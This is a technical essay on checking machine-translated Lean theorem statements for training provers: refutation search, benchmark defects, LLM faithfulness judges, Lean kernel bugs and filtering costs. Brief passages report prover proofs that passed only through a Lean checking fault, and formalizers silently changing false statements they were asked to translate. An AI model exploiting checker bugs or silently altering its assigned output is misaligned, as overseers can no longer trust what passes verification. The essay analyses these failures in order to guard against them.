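To refute a statement, a prover has to prove the negation of all of it, including the hypotheses. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) gives its prover this instruction explicitly: every variable and hypothesis goes inside the negation. Without its two hypotheses, for example, the earlier inequality $\sqrt{xy} \le \frac{x+y}{2}$ is false. The correct negation is that it does not hold for all real x and y, and one counterexample proves this:

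```lean
example : ¬ ∀ x y : ℝ, √(x * y) ≤ (x + y) / 2 := by
  intro h
  have h1 := h (-1) (-1)
  norm_num at h1
```

The proof uses the counterexample x = y = −1. If a developer negated only the conclusion, the new statement would be that the inequality fails for *every* x and y, which is also false because the inequality holds at x = y = 1. The prover could prove neither version, so the false problem would stay in the collection.

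Mistranslations are often easy to refute because they tend to fail in extreme cases. In one olympiad problem, the midpoint of every pair of 997 points in a plane is coloured red, and the task is to prove that there are at least 1,991 red points. An early version in CombiBench did not require the points to be different. Putting all 997 points in the same place refutes that version, because there is then only one red point.

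Xin and colleagues searched for a proof and a refutation of each statement in parallel. Each search had a fixed limit on attempts, and both stopped as soon as either succeeded. The researchers trained the next prover on the refutations as well as the proofs. The negation of a false statement is a true theorem, so even a mistranslated problem could provide a valid training example.

Their experiments don't measure how much computation the parallel search saved, but a hypothetical example gives an idea. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 statements, 20% of them false, and a prover may make up to 100 attempts at each. Proving a true statement or refuting a false one takes 10 attempts on average.

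| | Attempts with proof search only | Attempts with both searches |
|---|---|---|
| 800 true statements | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| 200 false statements | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Total | 28,000 | 20,000 |

Searching only for proofs uses 71% of the attempts on unprovable statements. Also searching for refutations in parallel doubles the attempts spent on each true statement but lowers the total by 29%. With these numbers, the parallel search reduces the total within one round if more than about 11% of the statements are false. It saves more over several rounds of expert iteration, because each false statement leaves the collection once refuted. Without refutations, the prover would spend another 20,000 attempts on the false statements in every round.

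FormalMATH combined this test with other filters. Yu and colleagues generated several translations of each problem and first removed those that didn't compile, which left 92.4%. Several language models then compared the translations with the original problems, and only the 32.7% that passed every model's check remained. Finally, a prover tried to prove the negation of each remaining statement, which removed 1.6% of the original total. One of these statements gave {6, 9, 15} as the complete set of solutions, but the prover showed that 7 was also a solution.

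The automatic filters kept about 30% of the statements. Twelve people at the level of International Mathematical Olympiad medallists reviewed those and kept 72.09% of them, or 21.7% of the original total. The paper's abstract reads as if 72.09% were the share that passed the automatic filters, not the expert review.

The low yield of the negation test does not mean that false statements are rare. The language models had already removed most of the mistranslations, and the prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, is weak by current standards. FormalMATH also had no test for contradictory hypotheses, and at least one vacuous problem got past both the filters and the experts. It is about a sequence in which, for every positive integer n, the terms $a_d$ for all divisors d of n add up to $2^n$. With the names changed, the Lean version is:

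```lean
theorem divisor_sum (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (h : ∀ n, ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) : ∀ n, n ∣ a n := by
  sorry
```

Ammanamanchi and colleagues list this problem because it allows n = 0. In Mathlib, the set of divisors of 0 is empty, so the sum is 0, while $2^0$ is 1. The hypothesis therefore implies 0 = 1, and a prover can get any conclusion from it with `simpa using h 0`. Because this makes the statement provable, the negation test could never have rejected it.

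### Defects in published test sets

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran 12 static checkers on five well-known test sets: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMATH, CombiBench and ProverBench. Two of the checkers are low-compute versions of the more demanding filters. One tries to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses with simple tactics, and the other looks for counterexamples among small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10.

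They sort defects by where they arise, because each kind needs a different repair. Translation errors include missing hypotheses, dropped sub-questions, wrong definitions and mistakes involving Lean's arithmetic conventions. Evaluation loopholes let a testing program accept something that isn't a genuine proof. Maintenance problems build up as Lean and Mathlib change and as people copy and edit the test sets. For example, Mathlib had no definition of a perfect set, a notion from topology, when ProofNet appeared, so one ProofNet problem spelled out the definition. A later version uses Mathlib's new definition, which comes with ready-made lemmas. The two versions are mathematically equivalent but give a prover different exercises. The researchers also count faulty source problems under maintenance.

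The checkers produced 4,833 findings across 13 published versions of the five sets. Most are warnings: 1,518 concern possible division by zero and 796 concern subtraction of natural numbers. Only 398 come with a certificate that Lean can check. Some of the results were:

| Test set and version | Problems | Findings | Certified | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMATH | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 | 55 |
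| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 | 5 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 | 5 |
| ProofNet, corrected | 371 | 67 | 1 | 1 |
| miniF2F, Yang's version, November 2023 | 488 | 79 | 13 | 5 |
| miniF2F, Yang's version, current | 488 | 135 | 6 | 0 |
| miniF2F, Harmonic's version | 485 | 74 | 0 | 0 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 | 1 |

Dividing 4,833 by the total of 10,318 problems would not give an error rate, because the 13 versions overlap heavily and two of them contain identical formal statements. One statement can also trigger several warnings, and many warnings are harmless. In Yang's version of miniF2F, warnings rose from 79 to 135 while certified defects fell from 13 to 6.

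The certified total also needs careful reading, because half of it, 199 findings, consists of axiom declarations in ProverBench. An axiom makes Lean accept a claim without proof, so a prover could cite it instead of proving the claim. That is a good reason to ban axioms from problem files, but an axiom isn't necessarily false. The audit's own example, that −a/(1 + a) is greater than −1 whenever a is greater than −1, is true.

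The other 199 certificates, 79 of them counterexamples, are more serious. FormalMATH's 55 counterexamples amount to about 1% of its problems. These false statements had passed a compiler, several language models, a prover and a human expert before a search through small values exposed them. Quick tests are therefore still worth running after more laborious ones. People wrote or reviewed the problems in these published test sets, so unreviewed translations probably contain many more errors.

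Certificates are also more reliable than an expert's impression that a statement is wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list a linear algebra problem as defective because its translation omits the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional, which they call essential. The theorem is true without that condition, because it only requires a subspace that complements the kernel of a linear map. The axiom of choice, which Mathlib uses, guarantees such a subspace in every vector space. A proof in Lean would have shown that the translation is true, though more general than the textbook exercise.

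### Statements that stay undecided

A prover's failure to prove a statement does not show that the statement is false. The instructions in *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* warn against this inference and require any disproof to give a concrete counterexample or a proof of the negation. If the prover finds neither a proof nor a disproof, the statement stays undecided. Some statements cannot be proved or disproved from the standard axioms, but when a competition problem stays undecided, the usual reason is that the prover is too weak or has run out of attempts.

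A small experiment by Ammanamanchi and colleagues shows that a prover's failure is weak evidence that a problem is defective. They chose 20 problems with certified defects, corrected them by hand, and gave both versions to two provers. Neither prover solved any of the originals, which were unprovable. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. DeepSeek's prover failed on both versions of the other 17, so a developer could not have used its failures to distinguish the defective versions from the corrected ones.

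In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) use the same two-sided test to evaluate formalizers. They take correct steps of mathematical reasoning, alter each one to make it wrong, and have a formalizer translate both versions. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 then tries to prove and to refute each translation, and the result is inconclusive if it can do neither. If the prover refutes the translation of a correct step or proves the translation of a wrong one, the formalizer has made a mistake.

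A weak prover does limited harm in this benchmark. It leaves more results inconclusive, so it finds fewer of the formalizer's mistakes, but it never reports a mistake without proof. In a training collection, however, false statements that the prover can't refute stay among the unsolved problems and use up attempts.

Cornish and colleagues also found that formalizers often turn false input into a provable statement. In one example, the researchers changed a correct value of 45 to 51 in a reasoning step that started from $3^x = 5$. Kimina's formalizer had made x a real number when translating the correct version, but made it a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, so the statement became vacuous and therefore provable. An attempt to refute it would fail, but proving `False` from the hypothesis should be easy. Neither test can detect when a formalizer replaces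 a false claim with a different, true one. All four specialized formalizers in the study often made such silent corrections, and four general-purpose models made them less often. Among the specialized formalizers, Goedel's preserved correct steps best but also made the most silent corrections on the three harder sets of problems.

Strong provers can also waste a lot of effort on a false statement. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents helped formalize part of statistical learning theory, and three false statements survived the AI's own repeated checks. One of them bounded the area under a curve by the area of a rectangle, which works if the curve only rises or only falls, but this curve did neither. The agent kept leaving `sorry` in place of the proof and suggesting larger and larger rewrites. The problem became clear only when a person constructed counterexamples. *AI4SLT*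 recommends rechecking the statement when a `sorry` persists.

Undecided statements also reduce the benefit of searching for refutations. Suppose that 100 of the 800 true statements in the hypothetical batch of 1,000 are too hard for the prover. Each of these uses 100 attempts if the prover searches only for proofs, and 200 if it also searches for refutations. The totals for the batch become 37,000 and 38,000 attempts, so searching for refutations no longer saves attempts in the first round. It still helps in later rounds, because the prover has removed the 200 false statements.

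A developer can discard undecided statements or keep them and try again with a stronger prover. Discarding them also removes true problems that are slightly too hard for the current prover, which are the most useful for later training. Systems that can solve every problem in PutnamBench would probably leave few competition problems undecided, but they may be too expensive to run on a million statements.

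### Bugs in Lean itself

The last two filters also depend on the kernel. The bug that Lean's developers fixed in July 2026 came to light after the kernel accepted a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Its author had produced the disproof with AI assistance, and it relied on a missing check in the kernel's handling of a complicated kind of data type. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the error was in the program, not in Lean's underlying logic. The developers had a fix ready one hour after receiving the report. An outdated version of nanoda, an independent kernel, also accepted the false proof because of an unrelated bug that its developers had already fixed.

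Other bugs followed as people used AI to search for them. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three more ways to prove `False`, which a researcher found with OpenAI's internal models. The September release fixed them. All three need specially constructed input, so an ordinary translated problem would not trigger them by accident. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the next release came with four additional kernels and a command that checks a project with all of them. One of these kernels, con-leche, has a formal proof that it is consistent, provided that set theory is. In *Riemann con leche*, its creator, Breitner (2026), wrote in December that no AI agent seemed to have tried to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

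Training rewards whatever passes the check, including proofs that pass only because of a bug. Before version 4.20, a fault outside the kernel could make Lean report no errors for a theorem the kernel had never checked. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that at least three published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this fault. They recommend using a patched version of Lean, listing the axioms behind each proof and rejecting proofs that use unexpected axioms. They also suggest declaring unsolved problems with `proof_wanted` instead of `sorry`. Lean lets later proofs use a theorem whose proof is `sorry`, so a prover could pass the check just by citing the unsolved problem.

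## Checking that a statement says what the original problem says

Lean never receives the English problem, so compiling, proving or refuting a formal statement cannot show that it means the same thing. Cornish and colleagues illustrate this with an absurd formalizer that writes 0 = 0 for every correct piece of reasoning and 0 = 1 for every incorrect one. Everything it writes compiles, and a prover can prove every 0 = 0 and refute every 0 = 1. This formalizer would get a perfect score on their benchmark, although its output contains none of the original mathematics.

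Whether a formal statement is true is an even poorer guide to whether it matches the original, because formalizers often silently correct false input. To measure this, Cornish and colleagues altered 12,784 correct reasoning steps, and three language models judged that, on average, 97.8% of the alterations did make the step wrong. The researchers also tried cruder alterations, made by rules such as changing the last number in a step. The share of altered steps that Goedel's formalizer turned into provable statements then rose by 9 to 11 percentage points on the three harder sets of problems. The researchers suggest that a strong formalizer can detect crude mistakes more easily and so corrects more of them. The rules sometimes leave a step true, for example by changing "17 is odd" to "13 is odd", which could also raise the share, but the results for the other three specialized formalizers changed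 much less.

A model can also correct a proof when asked only to translate it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$, and asked the model to translate it into Lean. The proof relied on the wrong factorization, $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorization, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$.

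Silently correcting an error in the original problem may do little harm when the translation is used to train a prover. If a textbook contains a misprint, the corrected theorem is a better exercise than the false one. But proving the translation is then no evidence that the original was right, and a formalizer trained on pairs of original and corrected problems learns to change the problems it translates.

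### Translating the statement back

One way to check the meaning is to have a language model translate the Lean statement back into English without seeing the original, and then compare the two English versions. A dropped condition or a changed number may then stand out. The method fails when statements with different meanings read the same in English. Buzzard's false Fermat statement translates literally as "no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when n is greater than 2". Many readers would accept this as Fermat's Last Theorem because they don't count 0 as a natural number, but 0 is a natural number in Lean, which makes the statement false.

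*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) compares the formal versions instead. Its method translates a rule from the Texas statutes into logic, back into English and into logic again, then checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. However, if the first translation drops a condition, the English and the second logical version will lack it too, and the check will pass. Bastounis and colleagues add that a back-translation needs its own check, because it can be as unfaithful as the original translation.

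### Asking language models to judge

The revised version of *Beyond Compilation* measures how far developers can trust language models to judge faithfulness. An agent built on GPT-5.2 translated 227 statements from four free university textbooks on algebra, topology, real analysis and complex analysis. The agent could get a draft from a formalizer called Herald, look up names in Mathlib and read compiler errors. The researchers accepted a translation if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro rated its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10.

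The agent's translations compiled for 198 statements (87.2%), but the judges accepted only 131 (57.7%). To find out whether the judges were right, the researchers asked people with graduate training in mathematics or computer science to review three groups of translations. One group came from Aristotle, a theorem-proving system made by the company Harmonic.

| Translations reviewed | Reviewers | Result |
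|---|---|---|
| 70 of the agent's that the judges had accepted | One | 67 faithful (95.7%) |
| All 67 of the agent's that compiled but the judges had rejected | Three | 54 unfaithful (80.6%) |
| 59 of Aristotle's, for randomly chosen statements | Three | Majority agreed with the automatic verdict on 54 (91.5%) |

The judges rarely accepted an unfaithful statement, but about one in five of the agent's translations that they rejected was faithful. Using two judges instead of one made little difference, since Gemini accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted across all the systems tested. Different language models tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The method still did better than LeanScorer, an earlier method that combines a judge's scores for parts of a statement. On Aristotle's translations, LeanScorer agreed with the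 human majority in 45 of 59 cases.

The human verdicts are also imperfect. Pairs of reviewers agreed on only 76% to 91% of Aristotle's translations, and two of the three reviewers were also authors of the study. Later checks in Lean showed that a majority of the reviewers had accepted at least three unfaithful statements. One omitted the condition a ≤ b and was false without it.

The agent's real errors include some that are hard to see. One textbook exercise says that a nonempty set of real matrices that is closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. In substance, the agent wrote:

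```lean
theorem one_mem (n : ℕ) (G : Set (Matrix (Fin n) (Fin n) ℝ))
    (hne : G.Nonempty) (hmul : ∀ A ∈ G, ∀ B ∈ G, A * B ∈ G)
    (hinv : ∀ A ∈ G, A⁻¹ ∈ G) : 1 ∈ G := by
  sorry
```

This statement omits the textbook's unstated assumption that every matrix in the set is invertible, though it looks like a word-for-word translation. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies every hypothesis but doesn't contain the identity. Gemini gave this translation 10, GPT-5.2 gave it 6, and the three reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2. A back-translation probably wouldn't reveal the error either, because the natural English for `hinv` is "closed under inverses".

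In another exercise, a complex function g has a logarithm, meaning an analytic function G with $g = e^G$, exactly when g is never zero and turns every loop in its domain into a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The agent's translation of the loop condition requires only that, for every loop in the domain, *some* loop can shrink to a point. A loop that stays at one point always satisfies this, whatever g is. The translation therefore means that every function without zeros has a logarithm, which is false. For example, g(z) = z on the complex plane without 0 has no zeros and no logarithm. Both judges gave this translation a 4, and all three reviewers rejected it.

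Seven other systems translated the statements in one attempt without tools, and between 4.6% and 27.3% of their translations were accepted. No one had reviewed these systems' rejected translations by hand, so the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol review them. For six of the seven systems, the two models classified 78% to 100% of the rejections as real translation errors. On 69 rejected translations that people had also reviewed, the models found 47 of the 57 errors.

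### How much compiler feedback helps

The researchers also ran the agent with every combination of its three tools. The table shows the percentage of the 227 statements that compiled and the percentage accepted.

| Other tools | Compiled without feedback | Accepted without feedback | Compiled with feedback | Accepted with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8% | 19.8% | 89.4% | 55.9% |
| Drafts from Herald | 28.6% | 24.7% | 91.2% | 53.7% |
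| Search | 48.0% | 35.2% | 83.3% | 58.1% |
| Both | 53.3% | 37.0% | 87.2% | 57.7% |

On average, letting the agent read compiler errors raised the share of statements that compiled by 49.3 percentage points and the share that the judges accepted by 27.2, so nearly half of the extra statements that compiled failed the judges' check. Search raised the two shares by 9.7 and 8.5 points, so the judges accepted almost all of the extra statements that compiled. Herald's drafts raised them by 4.0 and 1.0 points.

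Feedback is still by far the most useful tool. When the researchers added it to an agent with no other tools, 90 statements became acceptable and only 8 became unacceptable. But measuring progress by compilation greatly overstates the benefit. A high number of steps is a useful warning sign. With feedback available, the judges accepted 82.9% of translations that took one or two steps, compared with 11.5% of those that took 19 or more. Long runs probably involve harder statements as well as riskier repairs, so the comparison doesn't show that the repairs caused the errors.

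### When formalizers become better than their judges

The researchers later tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with GPT-5.2 as the only judge. With one attempt and no tools, 94.3% of Astra's translations and 96.0% of Opus's compiled, and GPT-5.2 accepted 83.3% of each model's statements. It had accepted 20.7% of its own one-attempt translations.

The judge, GPT-5.2, rejected 54 of the two models' translations. The automatic review classified only 4 of these as translation errors. It attributed 32 rejections to mistakes by the judge, 11 to faulty textbook statements and 7 to one or both of these causes. Claude Opus 5.5 did the first stage of this review, so it was partly grading its own work. However, some of the judge's mistakes are certain. GPT-5.2 scored two identical translations 10 and 2. It also rejected a correct statement about permutations because it had miscalculated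 a product, as a check in Lean confirmed. In nine other cases, it accepted one model's translation and rejected the other's, although Lean proofs showed that the two were equivalent.

Giving the judge the relevant Mathlib definitions didn't help. When it regraded 16 rejected translations that people considered faithful, it accepted the same 8 with or without the definitions.

A judge's rejections become less informative as formalizers improve, even if the judge stays the same. Suppose that a fraction e of the statements that compile are unfaithful. The judge wrongly rejects a fraction f of the faithful statements and wrongly accepts a fraction m of the unfaithful ones. It then rejects e(1 − m) unfaithful statements and (1 − e)f faithful ones, as fractions of the total. The share of rejections that are real errors is

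$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m) + (1-e)f}.$$

The judge also accepts em unfaithful statements and (1 − e)(1 − f) faithful ones. The share of accepted statements that are unfaithful is therefore

$$\frac{em}{em + (1-e)(1-f)}.$$

For 1,000 statements that compile, with f and m both 10%, the results are:

| | 30% unfaithful | 1% unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful and rejected | 270 | 9 |
| Faithful and rejected | 70 | 99 |
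| Unfaithful and accepted | 30 | 1 |
| Faithful and accepted | 630 | 891 |
| Share of rejections that are real errors | 79% | 8% |
| Share of accepted statements that are unfaithful | 4.5% | 0.1% |

These figures are realistic. Extending the human reviews to all 198 of the agent's translations that compiled gives about 30% for e and 9% for both f and m. With Astra and Opus, 7% of the rejections were real errors, close to the 8% in the right-hand column.

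With the weaker formalizer, the judge is clearly worth using because it cuts the share of bad statements from 30% to 4.5%, though a million accepted statements would still include 45,000 bad ones. With the stronger formalizer, the judge discards 99 good statements to remove 9 bad ones. The results may be even worse in practice, because the errors that a strong formalizer still makes are probably subtle ones that judges also miss. If the judge accepted half of the bad statements, it would still discard 99 good ones but only reduce the share of bad statements from 1% to 0.56%.

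A judge can also discard good statements because they are written in an unusual way, so this kind of filter favours standard formulations. Of the 50 rejections that the review didn't count as translation errors, 20 were mainly due to an unusual but equivalent way of writing the statement.

When the original statement is false, it isn't clear what a faithful translation should be. The researchers found 18 defective statements among their 227. Two of these, about compactness of products of spaces, fail if one space is empty. Opus added the missing condition, while Astra translated the statements literally. GPT-5.2 gave the literal versions a score of 10 and rejected the corrected ones. For another statement, about the angle of a rotation, it accepted the corrected version and rejected the literal one.

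### Proving that two statements are equivalent

If a trusted Lean version of a problem already exists, a developer can compare a new translation with it inside Lean. The best-known method is BEq (Bidirectional Extended Definitional Equivalence), which Liu and colleagues published in 2025. A prover assumes the trusted statement and tries to prove the new one, then does the reverse. If both attempts succeed, the statements are equivalent.

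However, any two theorems are equivalent in this sense. A prover can assume Pythagoras's theorem and then prove that there are infinitely many primes without using the assumption. *Beyond Compilation* therefore limits the proof search and requires each proof to use the statement it assumes. A proof could still cite that statement without needing it, so the test is less trustworthy when the prover is very strong.

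The researchers applied this version of BEq to 183 pairs, each containing a translation that a human expert had confirmed and another accepted translation of the same statement. BEq proved 113 pairs equivalent. These included all 46 pairs written in essentially the same way, but only 67 of the 137 written differently. The other 70 stayed undecided. Failure to prove equivalence is thus weak evidence of a mistake, which helps explain why StepFun-Formalizer scored so much lower by provable equivalence than by human experts' judgment.

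*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) describes a method for checking a translation without a trusted version to compare it with. A language model writes small test statements, called probes, from the English problem. Some should follow from a correct translation and others should not. The method formalizes the probes, then runs Lean for up to 30 seconds to check whether the translation implies each one.

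For example, one theorem is that 8 divides $n^2 - 1$ for every odd n. A translation that omits "odd" implies that 8 divides $4^2 - 1 = 15$, which should not follow, so this probe exposes the mistake. A translation that instead replaces 8 with 4 is weaker than the original. A natural probe is that 8 divides $7^2 - 1 = 48$, which should follow from the original. Lean can prove this by arithmetic without using the translation, so the weaker theorem passes.

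Mohammad and Sheikh also propose checking whether probes imply the translation, but this has the same limitation, since any statement implies a true theorem. A perfect prover would get identical results for every true translation. Their theorem that enough probes will detect an error assumes that the prover never misses an implication and that some probes can expose the error. These assumptions conflict when the translation is true but doesn't match the original problem. The method can still work in practice because Lean's quick tactics often can't prove a probe without using the translation.

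On a benchmark of 2,183 pairs of English and Lean statements, the method detected 89.6% of unfaithful translations and wrongly flagged 3.0% of faithful ones. An ordinary language-model judge detected 63.3%. Compilation alone supposedly detected 41.2%, which is odd because Mohammad and Sheikh define the errors they study as ones that leave a statement well-typed. Their guarantee doesn't apply to these results. They estimate that Lean misses 7% of the implications it could prove, and they subtract 7 percentage points from the guaranteed detection rate for every probe, which puts it below zero with 32 probes.

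### Reading the statements

Human review is the standard for all the other checks. In *LEAN-GAP*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) are using it to formalize all 1,966 exercises in Dummit and Foote's *Abstract Algebra*, a standard graduate textbook. The team consists of advanced graduate students and mathematicians with doctorates. One person rewrites an exercise as a self-contained claim and prepares the Lean version, often from a model's draft. Once the Lean version compiles, a second person compares it with the English. The team had finished 430 exercises when they published, and found this comparison the slowest and most subtle part of the work.

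Translation was quick. OpenAI's current coding agent, also called Codex, produced at least one compiling Lean statement for 95.5% of the exercises. But Claude Opus 4.7 judged only 51.2% of Codex's files faithful. Lee and colleagues had not calibrated this judge against experts, so they use its scores only to compare models.

People make mistakes too, and AI can help find them. One exercise says that the inverse of a product $a_1 a_2 \cdots a_n$ in a group is the product of the inverses in reverse order. A human contributor's Lean version left the inverses in their original order, and Claude found the error. Another exercise says that, for an odd prime $p$ and a positive integer $n$, $(1+p)^{p^{n-2}}$ does not leave remainder 1 when divided by $p^n$. The Lean version translated this literally, and Aristotle refuted it with $n = 1$ and $p = 3$. In Lean, $1 - 2$ is 0 for natural numbers, so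 the expression becomes 4, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3. The textbook should have required $n$ to be at least 2.

Checking takes more work when a statement uses concepts that Mathlib lacks. The Hodge conjecture, with its 10,000 lines of extra definitions, is one example. Another, from Buzzard's post on Xena, is the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom Math formalized in October 2026. The statement's file imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-written Lean. A reader would need to check the roughly 5,600 lines of definitions, which include the 26 exceptional groups called sporadic. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

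This evidence is much weaker for a training problem. The classification is so specific that most mistakes in stating it would make it unprovable, but a short exercise can easily be missing a condition or have the wrong conclusion and still be provable. However, most competition problems use only concepts that Mathlib already has, so an expert can read each one quickly, but could not read a million of them.

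Even a quick check that the code states the main theorem can be worthwhile. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in around 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader could easily assume so.

### Is faithful translation beyond any algorithm?

Bastounis and colleagues argue that no computer program can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. They imagine a textbook with a numbered list of polynomials with integer coefficients. The author picks one, p, and defines n as the smallest natural number for which $p(n, x_1, \ldots, x_k) = 0$ has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that $(r+1)^2 = r^2 + 2r + 1$.

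The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if the equation has no solution for at least one value of n. Bastounis and colleagues say that if there is no such n, a faithful translator must not translate the remark, because anything Lean accepts would have a different meaning. A perfect translator would therefore have to determine, for every polynomial on the list, whether such an n exists.

No program can determine this, because deciding whether an equation of this kind has a solution is in general as hard as the halting problem (deciding whether a given program will ever stop), which no program can solve. The translator's task is harder still. Even with a hypothetical device that solved the halting problem, one could only test n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the search would never end if every equation had a solution. Bastounis and colleagues show that no other method using such a device works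 either when there are nine or more unknowns. They then extend the argument and conclude, informally, that faithful autoformalization is "harder than any computational problem".

A developer might hope to avoid the problem by revising a translation until Lean accepts it, on the theory that Lean will reject an undefined r. But Lean can fill the gap with a default value. Bastounis and colleagues use the equation $x + y - n = 0$, which always has the solution x = n, y = 0, so the required n doesn't exist. A simplified version of their code is:

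```lean
def NoSolution (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ n
noncomputable def leastN : ℕ := sInf {n | NoSolution n}
noncomputable def r : ℚ := 1 / (leastN + 1)

theorem square : (r + 1) ^ 2 = r ^ 2 + 2 * r + 1 := by ring
```

`sInf` gives the smallest number in a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. Here the set is empty, so r equals 1 and Lean accepts the proof.

The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't limit how often a translator can be right about ordinary problems. Similarly, no program can decide in general which statements are provable, yet several systems have solved every problem in PutnamBench. The theorem's hard cases are equations with many unknowns, chosen so that no general method can determine whether they have solutions. In most competition problems, the objects either clearly exist or must be shown to exist as part of the problem.

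The argument also depends on a strict standard of faithfulness. A translator who doesn't know whether n exists could still write "if n is the smallest such number, then the identity holds." Bastounis and colleagues could reply that this conditional version means something different, because the textbook statement presupposes that n exists. But a human translator who couldn't settle the question would have no better option, so by this standard people can't translate mathematics faithfully in every case either.

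Default values can hide mistakes in a formal statement, whatever the theorem. The formal version of the donut problem used `IsLeast`, which requires the smallest price to exist. If a mistake in the statement meant that no price qualified, the statement would be false, and a prover might refute it. With `sInf`, the result would be a default value, so the mistake could go unnoticed.

Bastounis and colleagues also give real examples from OpenAI's 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. In one, a lemma in the written paper controls m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, whereas the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. They argue that the Lean code doesn't verify the written argument, though they accept that it establishes the main theorem and don't claim that the written proof is wrong. A mismatch between a written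 proof and its Lean version matters less for training problems, which consist only of statements.

One published response, *From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026), accepts the theorem and proposes converting both texts to a common logical structure. Whenever the conversion works, a mismatch such as m + 4 against m + 5 becomes easy to detect. To handle unclear cases, *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) supplies the definitions surrounding a statement, writes out any unstated assumptions and allows the verdict "undecidable". This verdict is compatible with the theorem, which rules out a checker that always reaches the right answer but not one that sometimes leaves a case undecided.

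Everyday ambiguity is probably a bigger problem for training sets than undecidable equations. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes that an ambiguous sentence can have several faithful translations. If a problem says "natural number" and makes sense whether or not 0 is included, two careful translators may write different theorems, and a judge that compares answers with only one of them will reject the other.

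## What each accepted problem costs

Quesnel and Sileo object that rejection sampling is expensive because so many candidates are invalid, but they don't say how expensive. A simple model gives an estimate. Suppose each candidate passes all the checks with probability p, whatever happened to the earlier ones, and let N be the average number of candidates for one acceptance. The developer always makes at least one candidate. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the developer is back at the start, with N more candidates to go on average. So

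$$N = 1 + (1-p)N, \quad \text{which gives} \quad N = \frac{1}{p}.$$

One accepted statement takes an average of two candidates at a pass rate of 50% and a hundred at 1%. Pass rates have risen sharply with newer models. In the textbook tests in *Beyond Compilation*, the judge accepted 20.7% of GPT-5.2's one-attempt translations and 83.3% of GPT-6 Astra's, so the average fell from 4.8 candidates per accepted statement to 1.2.

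### The order of the checks

A candidate usually faces several checks, and each later check runs only on the survivors of the earlier ones. Let g be the cost of writing a candidate. With three checks, let $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ be their costs and $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ the shares of candidates that pass each one. The cost per accepted statement is

$$\frac{g + c_1 + q_1c_2 + q_1q_2c_3}{q_1q_2q_3}.$$

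The cost of each accepted problem is the average amount spent on a candidate, including candidates that fail partway, divided by the share of candidates that pass every check.

For example, suppose that writing a translation costs 1 cent, compiling it 0.1 cent and asking a judge model 1 cent. An expert at $60 an hour reads it in two minutes, which costs $2. Compilation passes 80% of candidates, the judge 50% and the expert 80%, and for simplicity these shares stay the same in any order. The costs for 1,000 translations, of which 320 pass everything, are:

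| | Compile, judge, expert | Judge, compile, expert | Expert, judge, compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Compiling | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.40 |
| Judging | $8.00 | $10.00 | $8.00 |
| Expert reading | $800.00 | $800.00 | $2,000.00 |
| Total | $819.00 | $820.50 | $2,018.40 |
| Per accepted statement | $2.56 | $2.56 | $6.31 |

Nearly all of the saving comes from leaving the expert until last. Swapping the two cheap checks changes the total by only $1.50.

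The best order also depends on the share of candidates each check rejects. Suppose one check costs a and rejects a share r of candidates, while another costs b and rejects a share s. Running them in that order costs a + (1 − r)b per candidate, and the reverse order costs b + (1 − s)a. The first order is cheaper when a/r is less than b/s, so a developer should sort checks by cost per rejection, lowest first, which can put a cheap check near the end if it rejects almost no candidates.

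In FormalMATH, automatic filters kept about 30% of the translations and experts accepted 72% of those, so each accepted problem took 1.4 expert readings. Without the filters, it would have taken about 4.6.

### Problems that fail on every try

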